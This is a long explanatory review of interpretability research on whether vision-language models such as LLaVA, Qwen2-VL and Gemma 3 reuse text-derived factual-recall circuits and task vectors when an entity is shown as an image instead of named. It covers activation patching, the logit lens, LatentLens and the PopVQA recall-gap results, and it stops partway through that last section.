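# Reuse of text-derived circuits and task representations for visual inputs in language models

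## Background: images inside a language model, and the two text mechanisms in question

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers often build one by starting with a language model trained only on text, called the backbone, and adding a component that converts images into vectors the backbone can process. Before it receives any images, the backbone can already recall facts such as a famous person's spouse or birthplace, and it can infer a task from a few examples in its prompt. Researchers understand, at least roughly, how text models do these two things. It is much less clear whether VLMs use the same mechanisms when an image replaces a word.

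*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) shows that LLaVA-Vicuna-7B, an open VLM, can recall facts about Stonehenge when a question names the monument, but fails to when the question only refers to a picture of it. Ashok and colleagues designed their wider experiment to rule out the possibility that the VLM simply does not recognise the object. They kept a question only if the VLM could name the object in the picture and could also answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. They discarded questions that the VLM got right from a meaningless image, such as random pixels, since it must have been guessing. On the remaining questions, accuracy still fell by more than half, on average, when the question referred to the object only by its picture.

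So the network contains the fact and can recognise the entity, but it does not connect the two. To see where the connection might break, we need to know how an image enters a language model and what the model normally does with a name.

### The path of an image

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a vector. An image has to arrive in the same form. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, set out the route for LLaVA, a family of open VLMs on which much of the detailed research relies. An image X_v enters a vision encoder g, a network pretrained on pictures, which outputs a series of feature vectors, Z_v = g(X_v). A small trained map W, the projector, then carries these features into the space of the language model's word vectors:

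H_v = W·g(X_v)

The vectors in H_v are the image tokens. The ordinary tokenizer and embedding layer turn the question X_t into a sequence of word vectors, H_t. The model joins the two sequences end to end and runs the backbone f on them to compute f([H_v, H_t]).

From that point on, an image token is a vector of the right length at a numbered position, just like a word token, but it need not resemble the vector of any actual word. An entity's name takes up a few adjacent tokens, while its picture spreads over many positions, so the entity has no single position in the image.

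Inside the backbone, each position carries a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer adds two contributions to it. In simplified notation, for the vector x at layer l,

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a is the output of the attention sublayer and m the output of the MLP sublayer, a small feed-forward network. Attention is the only part that moves information from one position to another. The MLP sublayer processes each position separately. After the last layer, an output layer converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and the logits become probabilities for the next token.

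In these models, each position can attend to earlier positions but not later ones. When the image comes before the question, as in the formula above, the image tokens therefore pass through all the layers without any information about the question. Similarly, a name at the start of a sentence passes through them without any information about the words that follow, which matters for how recall works.

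### Three ways to build a VLM

Not every VLM follows this plan. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) divides the models it tests into adapter-based, native and cross-attention designs. An adapter-based VLM, such as LLaVA-1.5, Pixtral or Qwen2.5-VL, joins a pretrained language model to a vision encoder through a lightweight connecting module. A native VLM, such as Gemma 3 or Llama 4 Maverick, is trained on images and text together from the beginning. In a cross-attention VLM, such as Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, the backbone has extra attention blocks that attend directly to the vision encoder's output, so the image need not occupy positions in the input sequence. Other researchers use the terms late fusion and early fusion for roughly the difference between adapter-based and native models. In Mantis-Fuyu, an early-fusion model, the "vision encoder" is just a linear projection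 of raw image patches.

These labels are only a rough guide to how much of the original text model survives. InstructBLIP freezes both the language model and the vision encoder and trains only the module between them. LLaVA trains a projection and also updates the language model's weights. Qwen2.5-VL counts as adapter-based too, but Venhoff and colleagues put its multimodal training at over four trillion tokens. After that much training, it seems a stretch to regard the backbone as a text model with image input added.

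Papers also differ in which text-only model they treat as the VLM's backbone. Venhoff and colleagues compare LLaVA-1.5-7B with Llama-2-7B-chat. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2025) compares LLaVA-v1.5 with Vicuna, a chat model tuned from Llama. A difference between a VLM and a text-only relative may therefore come from the visual training or from other tuning. Native models have no text-only original, so one can only compare runs of the same network, giving it the name in one run and the picture in another.

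### How researchers look inside

Some tools show what an activation (any internal vector of the network) causes. Others show what information it contains, which is a weaker finding.

Activation patching is the main causal tool. Researchers run the model on one input and save an activation, then run it on a different input and overwrite the corresponding activation with the saved one. If the output changes accordingly, the activation carried something the output depends on. For example, Cohen and colleagues patch the image-token activations from a run on one entity's picture into a run on another's, then check which entity the model names. A related technique, attention knockout, blocks one position from attending to another in selected layers and measures how much performance drops.

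Patching every component in turn is expensive. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Researchers choose a measure L of how much the output has changed, make one backward pass to get the gradient of L with respect to each activation, and multiply that gradient by the difference between the activation's values in the two runs:

estimated effect ≈ gradient of L × (H_clean − H_corrupted)

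with the products added up over the entries of the vector. This is a straight-line approximation to a network that is anything but linear, so an actual patch remains the better evidence wherever someone has done one.

Back-patching is an intervention that copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier layer, at the same position, during a second run on the same input. The network's middle layers then process the partly processed representation again, without further training.

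A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label, such as which object an image shows. Ashok and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of LLaVA-Vicuna-7B to flag answers that were likely to be wrong, and reached over 92% accuracy. High accuracy shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the activations, but not that the rest of the network uses it.

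Finally, the logit lens applies the model's output layer to an intermediate activation, as though the computation had stopped there, and lists the highest-scoring words. It works as well as it does because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so intermediate vectors share a space with the final one. Geva, Bastings and colleagues, who use this kind of projection heavily in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), warn that it only approximates what a vector encodes, especially in early layers. An early layer may therefore contain information even when the lens produces meaningless words.

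### How a text model recalls a fact

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Space Needle, is located in the city of, Seattle). The prompt gives the subject and relation, and the model must produce the object. The standard account of how it does this comes from three studies of text-only models published between 2022 and 2024. Those models are small and old by now, and later work has complicated the account in several places, but researchers still have it in mind when they ask whether an image reaches "the" recall mechanism.

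In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find out which activations a factual answer depends on. The method has three runs. In the clean run, the model gets the prompt and the researchers save all its activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which obscures the subject and makes the right answer less likely. In the last run, they keep the noise but restore one saved activation, and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

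They did this for 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the sublayers' contributions separately at that token recovered up to 6.6 points for the MLP sublayers and 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP sublayers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject and output stored properties of it, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence.

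The last token of the name is a natural place for this. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the last token is the first with access to the whole name.

Geva and colleagues filled in the steps between the name and the answer, using GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Their example is the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". On their account three things happen:

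1. In the early layers, MLP sublayers enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many attributes of the subject, whatever the sentence goes on to ask.
2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the last position extracts the one relevant attribute from the enriched subject.

To test the first step, the researchers measured enrichment by collecting words from Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject, projecting the vector at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary, and counting how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were in the collection. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, the high-scoring tokens include "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". The share of tokens found in the collection rose through the layers to nearly half. Cancelling the output of early MLP sublayers in GPT-2 lowered this share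 by about 88% on average, while cancelling attention lowered it by less than 30%.

They used attention knockout to find the order of the other two steps. Preventing the last position from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops at earlier layers, so information about the relation seems to reach the last position before information about the subject. To study extraction, they projected each attention sublayer's contribution to the last position onto the vocabulary. In 68.2% of queries to GPT-2, the eventual answer ranked first in at least one layer. The figure for MLP sublayers was 31.3%, so attention is the main route for extraction but evidently not the only one.

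Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied the last position more closely and found that several kinds of component contribute to the answer there, rather than a single lookup. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b and 106 hand-written prompts, and measured how much each component raises or lowers the logit of each possible answer. An attention sublayer consists of many units called heads, which they found to specialise. Subject heads attend to the name and promote facts about it largely regardless of the question. One of them promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country. Relation heads attend to the words of the relation and promote a whole class of answers, such as countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. MLP sublayers at the last position also promote the class that fits the relation, without favouring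 the correct answer within it.

The correct answer gets the highest logit because contributions from different components add up. "Italy" gets support both as a fact about the Colosseum and as the name of a country, while "Rome" has mostly the first kind of support and "Spain" only the second. Chughtai and colleagues attribute 18% of the final logit to subject heads, 24% to relation heads, 27% to mixed heads and 30% to MLP sublayers, leaving out several components that lowered the correct answer's logit.

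This changes the third step of the earlier account, in which Geva and colleagues describe the last position as using the relation to pick out the right attribute. Chughtai and colleagues did find heads whose attention to the subject depends on the relation, but only a handful, all to do with countries, and they judge the mechanism relatively unimportant in their examples. Their evidence is also narrow, coming mostly from one model and from categories such as sports, countries and cities. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, they found that some relation heads did favour the correct answer, because information about the subject had already moved to the relation's tokens. Larger models may well have more elaborate circuits.

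### What later work has qualified

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate where a model stores facts, then wrote new facts into a single MLP sublayer there with their own editing method, ROME. They took its success as support for their account. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested fact by fact whether tracing shows where to edit, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. If it does, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts that tracing locates at that layer. At layer 6, ROME's default in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was instead slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

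Edits at layer 6 nevertheless worked extremely well, as did edits at nearly every other layer tested. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored at that layer. Hase and colleagues still regard causal tracing as a reasonable way to learn where information sits during a run, but they reject using it to recommend where to intervene. The same objection applies to images. Suppose that an early MLP sublayer matters a great deal when the model gets a name and hardly at all when it gets a picture. That would be a good reason to suspect the sublayer, but showing that intervening on it repairs recall would take a separate experiment.

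*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLP sublayers in GPT-type models, but reports that in Qwen-based models factual associations are concentrated more in attention than in the MLP sublayers. This matters for images because the Qwen-VL series, used in much of the research, is built on Qwen language models. A test of early MLP activity alone could give a misleading result for those models, whether positive or negative.

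### Two facts in a row

To answer a question about a picture, the model has to identify who or what the picture shows and then retrieve a fact about that entity. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a two-hop task, identification followed by extraction. Researchers had already found one way the second hop can fail in two-hop questions posed in text, even when the model has both facts.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model must get from the song to John Lennon, the bridge entity, whom the prompt never names, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. To find when the network represents Lennon, they took the activation at the last token of the first hop, here "Imagine", and inserted it into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe whatever entity the activation encodes. This method, called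 Patchscopes, is more sensitive than the logit lens, and it detected bridge entities in early layers where they were not among the lens's top words.

In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity could first be decoded at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered the whole question correctly, and the final answer appeared at the end of the prompt at layer 13.5. When the model could recall both facts separately but got the combined question wrong, the bridge entity appeared at layer 11.9. Information in a transformer only moves forward through the layers. "Hopping too late" means that the bridge entity becomes available only after the computation has passed the layers holding the knowledge needed for the second hop, so the model can't use that knowledge.

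The layer numbers alone are not overwhelming evidence. Biran and colleagues tested six models, and the delay in wrong answers is clear in some and tiny in others. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong. They could decode the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the answer was right.

Back-patching gives stronger support. For up to 66% of the questions a model had answered incorrectly, copying an activation from some later layer back into an earlier one produced the right answer. In those cases, the model had the necessary information and could use it when given another pass through the layers. The 66% figure depends on choosing the best pair of layers for each question, so it measures how many failures are repairable in principle. A fixed choice of layers would probably repair fewer.

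Researchers disagree about how much two-hop reasoning text models do, because a model can sometimes answer without using the bridge entity. It may have seen "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" together so often that it can connect them without John Lennon. Biran and colleagues tried to filter out such cases by removing questions that the model could still answer after they deleted the source entity or the first relation from the prompt. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) object that this work deals with answers that are easy to guess from the relation but overlooks direct associations between the source entity and the answer. That seems a little harsh, since deleting the first relation was meant to catch those associations. But Yang, Kassner and colleagues do use a stricter filter, keeping only questions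 whose source entity and answer never occur together in a collection of about 4.8 billion documents.

On the remaining questions, results depended heavily on the kind of bridge. The best of 41 language models combined two facts they knew in over 80% of cases when the bridge was a country, but in only about 5% or 6% when it was a year. When the models could write out the intermediate step, accuracy was much higher and varied less between types of bridge. That fits the timing explanation, since a bridge entity that the model has written down re-enters as a word at the first layer. Language models can therefore do latent two-hop recall in text, but only within narrow limits. When a VLM struggles with a picture, part of the reason may be the general difficulty of chaining two steps, which has little to do with vision.

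### A task packed into one vector

The other text mechanism concerns what the model should do with its input. Given a prompt that lists "Greece : Athens", "Italy : Rome" and "Peru : Lima" and ends with "Japan :", a capable language model continues with "Tokyo". The word "capital" isn't in the prompt, so the model has to infer the relation from the examples. This is called in-context learning.

Luo and colleagues trace the current view of how this works to Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024), who proposed that the model forms a compact internal summary of the task from the examples. Researchers call this summary a task vector, or sometimes a function vector. It is an activation near the end of the prompt, usually at the last separator, here the colon after "Japan". At that position the network has access to all the examples and the new query, and it only has to produce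 an answer.

The test for a task vector is another use of activation patching. In one run the model receives a prompt p full of examples, and the researchers save the activation h at the separator, at some chosen layer. In another run it receives only a new query x, say "Egypt :", with no examples and no instruction. The researchers overwrite the activation at the same layer and the matching position with h, and let the model finish:

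h = f(p), then y = f_patch(x | h)

If the output is "Cairo", then h carried the task and not just the answer, because the query in the first run was a different country. Luo and colleagues use five examples per prompt, choose the layer on a separate validation set, and count a response as correct only if its first token matches the expected answer exactly.

In terms of the triples above, the task vector supplies the relation (capital) and the query supplies the subject (Egypt), but the network must still recall the object (Cairo) as it would for any other fact. The two mechanisms are therefore not independent in this example. If the model fails when a picture that stands for Egypt replaces the word, the task vector may not apply to image queries, or the picture may not trigger recall of what the model has stored about Egypt. Single-vector patching helps to separate these causes because it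 fixes the task and varies only the query.

### Three things "reuse" can mean

Claims that a VLM reuses a text mechanism for images can rest on quite different observations. Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature disappears once we identify which observations each claim rests on.

Sometimes a claim of reuse means that the same components are active, which is roughly the sense that Venhoff and colleagues have in mind. They compute attribution scores for each sublayer, once with the entity as text and once as an image, and check whether the high scores fall in the same places. This comparison is useful, but a component can matter in both runs and do different work in each. Chughtai and colleagues found that relation heads, and the MLP sublayers at the last position, respond to the wording of the question and depend little on the subject. If the wording stays the same when a picture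 replaces the name, those components would probably be active in both cases, even when the model never retrieves anything about the entity. Overlap at the entity's positions would therefore be stronger evidence of reuse than overlap at the end of the prompt.

A stricter claim is that the components are interchangeable. To test this, researchers isolate a circuit, a small set of components that suffices for a task, for the text version of the task and another for the image version. They then swap parts between the two circuits and check whether performance drops. Circuits with few components in common can still pass this test if the swapped parts do the same job, and sharing many components does not guarantee a pass.

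The third claim, about representations, is that a vector the model forms from one modality works when researchers insert it into a run on the other. Researchers can test this by moving a task vector from text examples to an image query, or by copying MLP outputs from a text-only backbone into a VLM that is processing an image. Success means that the rest of the network can use the vector in its new setting, but not necessarily that the model would have produced such a vector from the image unaided. For example, a VLM might build nothing useful from a picture of Stonehenge and still answer correctly once it receives the vectors produced from the word "Stonehenge". The later stages of recall in that VLM would be able to handle visual questions, but information from the image would not be reaching them.

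## How image tokens relate to word representations, layer by layer

For a picture of Stonehenge to trigger the same recall as the word "Stonehenge", the backbone has to receive or build vectors from the picture that it can process like the word. Researchers disagree about how early in the network such vectors exist, largely because they compare the image tokens with different things.

### Frozen language models that could use images

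*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) gave an early sign that pictures and words might be easy to connect. The researchers took a language model that had never been trained on images, kept its weights fixed, and trained only a linear map from a vision encoder's features into the model's input space. That could be enough for the model to caption images. A linear map can rotate, stretch and mix features but can't do much interpretation, so the encoder's features must already have had a structure that the language model could use.

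In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) looked for multimodal neurons, which respond to the same concept in different forms, such as a word and a picture. The transformers they examined were trained only on text, so any such neuron must have acquired its concept from words.

Captioning is a weak test of this kind of reuse, though, because a model can describe a picture of Stonehenge as "large stones in a field" without retrieving any stored facts about the monument.

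### What the projector delivers

Venhoff and colleagues measured how closely image tokens resemble words at the moment they enter the backbone. They ran 1,000 ImageNet images through the vision encoder and projector of three models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE. From each model they sampled 10,000 image tokens and compared them with the backbone's word embeddings, the vectors that the embedding layer assigns to text tokens. Their measure was cosine similarity:

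cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Its mean absolute value was about 0.06 to 0.08 in all three models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens are nearly orthogonal to the space of word embeddings and so fail to engage the backbone's early recall mechanisms.

The measurement alone doesn't establish that much. Even an image token that perfectly matched the embedding of "dog" would have a low average similarity to the vocabulary, because that embedding is unlike most others, so the nearest few words are more informative than the average. The average is also above chance. Two random directions in d dimensions have a mean absolute cosine of about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.012 for the 4,096 dimensions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. "Nearly orthogonal" therefore doesn't mean "unrelated" here, though the excess is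 poor evidence of meaning because it may only reflect a component that many of the vectors share.

A more basic problem is that the backbone never compares an image token with a list of word embeddings. Each attention head and MLP sublayer multiplies the token's vector by its own weights, and can extract information from directions that don't correspond to any single word. For example, one patch of a photograph might show red paint, a strip of metal and the corner of a window. No word describes that combination, and a useful vector for it need not be close to any word embedding.

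Text tokens also stop resembling their own input embeddings within a few layers. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured this in VLMs they built on frozen OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B backbones. A text token's similarity to its input embedding often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. Even ordinary text would therefore score poorly after a few layers if judged by its closeness to word embeddings.

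The projector measurement shows that these LLaVA models don't turn a picture into a sequence of vectors that resemble word embeddings. This matters for recall because the early MLP sublayers learned to enrich the representations of names and may not respond to a vector of a different form, however much information it holds.

### Evidence that alignment grows with depth

Several groups have found that image tokens become more like text as they pass through the backbone. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied the logit lens to image tokens and found that they gradually moved closer to the vocabulary. In later layers, the lens decoded patches to words for the objects at those locations. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives a typical example. For image tokens inside a picture of a plate, the lens returns nothing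 informative in the early layers, then "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward.

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) make this part of a wider claim that language models share semantic representations across languages and modalities. They argue that the tokens for an image of a cat gradually move towards the representation of the word "cat".

In a separate 2025 paper, *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues measured alignment with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to reconstruct activations from a few active features at a time. If an autoencoder trained on text activations can also reconstruct image activations accurately from few features, the two kinds of activations probably have a similar structure. By this measure too, alignment appeared in the middle to late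 layers.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, compared images directly with matching text. They wrote five tasks in two versions, so that a picture of several objects, for example, had a counterpart that listed the same objects in words. For each image token they found the most similar token in the matching text at the same layer, then averaged over the image:

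s(l) = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(vᵢ(l), tⱼ(l))

Here vᵢ(l) is the i-th of N image tokens at layer l, and tⱼ(l) ranges over the tokens of the matching text. The score rose with depth in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, at different rates. It became high only after later positions in the prompt had received most of the information they would get from the image. Because of this timing, Nikankin and colleagues then tried back-patching.

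Whether image and text representations converge also depends on how the VLM takes in the image. Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, trained models on the same data with different ways of feeding in the image. Most of their analysis used a small backbone, Qwen2.5-0.5B. When image tokens joined the input sequence in the usual way, image and text activations formed separate clusters in the middle layers and merged by the final ones. Text tokens changed most in the early layers and image tokens in the later ones. In two other designs, which injected visual features at each layer, the clusters never merged.

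Those other models could still use images. The better of the two came close to the standard design on most benchmarks and did worse mainly on video and on reading text in images. Convergence with text therefore can't be a general requirement for answering questions about a picture, although Suharitdamrong and colleagues suspect that it helps with reading. Their evidence for convergence is a projection onto three dimensions, which can show that image and text representations share some dominant component but not that a patch showing a cat ends up near the word "cat".

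*When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that the top logit-lens words for image tokens at layers 26 to 28 were often commas, "a" or "in". After the researchers removed a component common to text in general, the same tokens decoded to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". Some of the late convergence may therefore come from image tokens taking on the general form of text about to produce a next word. The score of Nikankin and colleagues could rise for the same reason, which could be tested by checking whether it rises less for mismatched images and texts.

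### Reading image tokens against words in context

Krojer and colleagues argue that earlier studies used the wrong reference points. Word embeddings represent words before the network has processed any context, and the logit lens is tied to the output layer. An image token in the middle of the network need not resemble the representations at either end. Their alternative, LatentLens, compares image tokens with the representations of words that the same backbone has processed as part of a sentence.

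LatentLens ran about three million short image descriptions through each backbone and stored vectors for the words in context at eight layers. For a given image token, it then found the five stored vectors, from any of those layers, with the highest cosine similarity to it. A patch of a clock tower might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five words related to the patch or its surroundings.

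Across 15 VLMs, GPT-5 judged an average of 68% of image tokens interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the nearest word embeddings and 24% with the logit lens. For nine of the models, Krojer and colleagues trained only a projector between a frozen vision encoder and a frozen language model. In most of these nine, between 60% and 85% of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens at every layer, including the input. With the logit lens, the share was below 25% in the lower layers and rose steeply later in most of the nine, a pattern that earlier studies took for late alignment.

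The logit lens can mislead by predicting a continuation instead of showing what an image token encodes. In one example, an image contained the written word "couch". LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", a continuation of that word.

The LatentLens study and the projector measurement by Venhoff and colleagues both include LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model's image tokens are close to perpendicular to word embeddings on average, yet more than half of them are interpretable with LatentLens. Since both findings hold for the same model, they don't contradict each other.

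The criterion behind these percentages is lenient. A token counts as interpretable if one of five words is related, even if that word names something elsewhere in the image. In one model whose projector had barely begun training, GPT-5 still classified about 12% of tokens as interpretable. Its classifications matched those of human annotators in 84% of cases. Krojer and colleagues write that the majority of image tokens are interpretable in all the models they studied, but their averages for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B are only 33% to 35%.

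The alignment also depends on what the projector learned to do. Training a projector only to help the model answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image reduced the interpretable share from 72% to 38%, and the remaining matches were generic words such as "upper" and "background". A linear projector did about as well as the usual three-layer one, which fits the earlier result of Merullo and colleagues.

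Image tokens can be highly interpretable even when the VLM makes poor use of the image. With DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without any text, image tokens were about as interpretable as with the other encoders, but the captions were much worse, averaging 4.4 out of 10 compared with 6.8. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the words they read off the tokens affect the model's behaviour.

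### Image tokens that start in the middle

LatentLens can also show which layer's text representations an image token most resembles. At the input, image tokens tended to match text representations from the middle of the network, often layer 8 or 16. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. They suggest that the vision encoder and projector have already combined information from context, as the backbone's first layers do for text tokens.

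In the models with frozen backbones, image tokens then changed little. Their similarity to their own input vectors often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers. Part of the reason may simply be vector length. Image token vectors in these models were often ten to a hundred times longer than text token vectors, and adding a layer's short output to a very long vector hardly changes its direction.

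The Mid-Layer Leap makes the rising curves that Nikankin and colleagues found harder to interpret, because their score compares image and text at the same layer. If an image token enters the network resembling text from layer 8 and doesn't change, its score will be low at layer 1 and much higher at layer 8, even though only the text representation has changed. This is roughly what happens in the frozen-backbone models.

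This is less true of models with extensive visual training. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which both groups studied, image tokens resembled layer-4 text representations when they entered the network, and from layer 1 onward they matched text representations from about the same depth. Their similarity to their input vectors fell from 0.96 to 0.10 across the layers. The image tokens therefore change considerably in this model, which makes their late rise in similarity to text harder to dismiss as an artefact of the comparison.

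A vector that starts out like mid-network text may both help and hinder factual recall. It can already represent what a patch shows, but the early MLP sublayers learned to work on vectors at an earlier stage of processing. Early alignment, as LatentLens defines it, is therefore compatible with Venhoff and colleagues' claim that LLaVA models fail to engage those sublayers.

### Making pictures from word vectors

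Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, dispute that image and text representations align late. They argue that sparse autoencoders give only indirect evidence about particular concepts, and that the logit lens favours late layers by construction. They made new images to match words, rather than analysing existing images.

They took the activation for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B and subtracted the average activation of 100 other words, which left a vector for what was distinctive about that word. They then adjusted the pixels of a plain grey image until the image tokens at that layer pointed in the same direction as the vector, and asked GPT-5 what the picture showed. If an independent model recognises Jupiter, the word's vector must have contained information about how Jupiter looks, in a form that image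 tokens share.

In images synthesised from layer 1 vectors, GPT-5 recognised around half of the animals and activities and about 70% of the seasons, though there are only four seasons. The questions behind these figures named the category, as in "What animal is in the image?". Without the category, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. Many of the images also contained the concept as written text, and Wybitul and colleagues did not count how many. Some of the apparent alignment between words and pictures may therefore come from this text rather than from depictions of the concept.

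Recognition collapsed at layers 15 and 20 of Gemma 3 4B and partly recovered later. A preliminary experiment on apples and oranges showed the same pattern. In the middle layers, the vectors for both words were more similar to white noise than to photographs of either fruit. In the early and late layers, each word's vector was reliably closer to photographs of its own fruit than to photographs of the other. InternVL 3 8B had no such drop in the middle layers. Raw similarity can evidently change unexpectedly across layers for reasons specific to one model, so comparing matching and mismatched pairs is much safer.

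The most important result for factual recall is that recognition of famous people was near zero at every layer tested. Wybitul and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove alignment is absent, since their search may have failed to find a suitable image. The test also requires a synthetic portrait good enough for GPT-5 to name the person. Still, their positive evidence covers things like animals and seasons, and the descriptions behind LatentLens come from everyday scenes. Neither gives much reason to think that a picture of a particular person is aligned with that person's name in the first few layers.

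Gemma 3 is also a favourable case because its language model's pretraining included images. The frozen-backbone results from Krojer and colleagues are better evidence that early alignment can arise without training the language model on images.

### When text comes before the image

All these comparisons treat an image token as depending only on the picture, which is correct when the image comes first in the prompt. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the text first and found that it changed the image tokens. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and simple images of coloured shapes.

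In one set of experiments, researchers asked the model to count shapes with some property, to say whether such a shape was present, or to name a shape from its position relative to another. They trained linear probes to tell from a shape's image tokens whether it was relevant to the question. The probes' accuracy started near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. When the researchers replaced the question with an empty prompt or only a description of the shapes, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer.

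To test whether the model used this information, they computed a reference vector, which is the average difference, over many images, between a shape's activations when it was relevant and when it wasn't. Adding this vector to an irrelevant shape, or subtracting it from a relevant one, should change the answer. For instance, if the model is asked how many green shapes are in an image that has one, adding the vector to a blue cross could make it answer "2".

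On questions the model had originally answered correctly, these interventions produced the intended change in about 60% of counting cases and nearly all cases in the other two tasks. Random vectors of the same length did consistently worse. Vectors from one task mostly worked on the others, though those from the position task transferred poorly to counting. The vectors also worked on photographs, so they seem to mark relevance in general rather than a property of a particular shape. The interventions were fairly large, covering blocks of 15 layers at a strength tuned on separate data, so the success rates are weak evidence of how strong the signal is in normal use.

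The wording of the prompt also changed how strongly image tokens represented colour and shape. Song and colleagues estimated a direction for each colour and shape from images with no preceding text. A prompt to focus on shape then moved the image tokens further along the direction for their own shape, with little change along the direction for their colour, and a prompt to focus on colour did the reverse. Removing this effect made the model less confident in its answers.

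Image tokens in this model therefore do more than hold fixed visual information for later words to use. But Song and colleagues studied visible properties, so it is still unknown whether an earlier mention of monuments, for example, would help the network convert a picture of Stonehenge into a form it can use for recall. LLaVA puts the image before the question, so it can adapt to the question only at positions after the image.

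## How much factual recall is lost when an entity is shown instead of named

Researchers measure the loss by asking the same factual question twice, once with the entity's name and once with its picture, and comparing the accuracies. The difference is the recall gap. Its size depends on which questions the researchers keep and which network answers the version with the name. Three benchmarks differ on both points, and their results range from no loss to a loss of about half.

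### PopVQA: one network, given a name or a picture

Cohen and colleagues built a dataset called PopVQA for this comparison. It contains 15,395 entity-image pairs from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, and is weighted towards entities whose pages get many views. Nearly two thirds are celebrities, and the rest are landmarks (18%), paintings (14.6%) and brand logos (3.8%). Each entity has at least two questions, based on triples such as (Robin Williams, spouse, Marsha Garces). The text version of this question asks "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?", and the image version shows his picture and asks for the spouse of the subject of the image.

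A model that doesn't recognise Robin Williams will fail the picture version of a question about him, whether or not it knows the fact being asked about. To exclude such failures, the researchers asked each VLM to name the subject of every picture and kept only the entities it named correctly. They computed accuracy for each entity and averaged over entities. The same VLM answers both versions, so a fact it never learned, or has forgotten, should lower both scores.

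| Model | Entities it could name | Accuracy with name | Accuracy with picture | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% | 18 | 39% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP encoder | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% | 16 | 43% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP encoder | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% | 18 | 47% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% | 12 | 18% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% | 4 | 9% |

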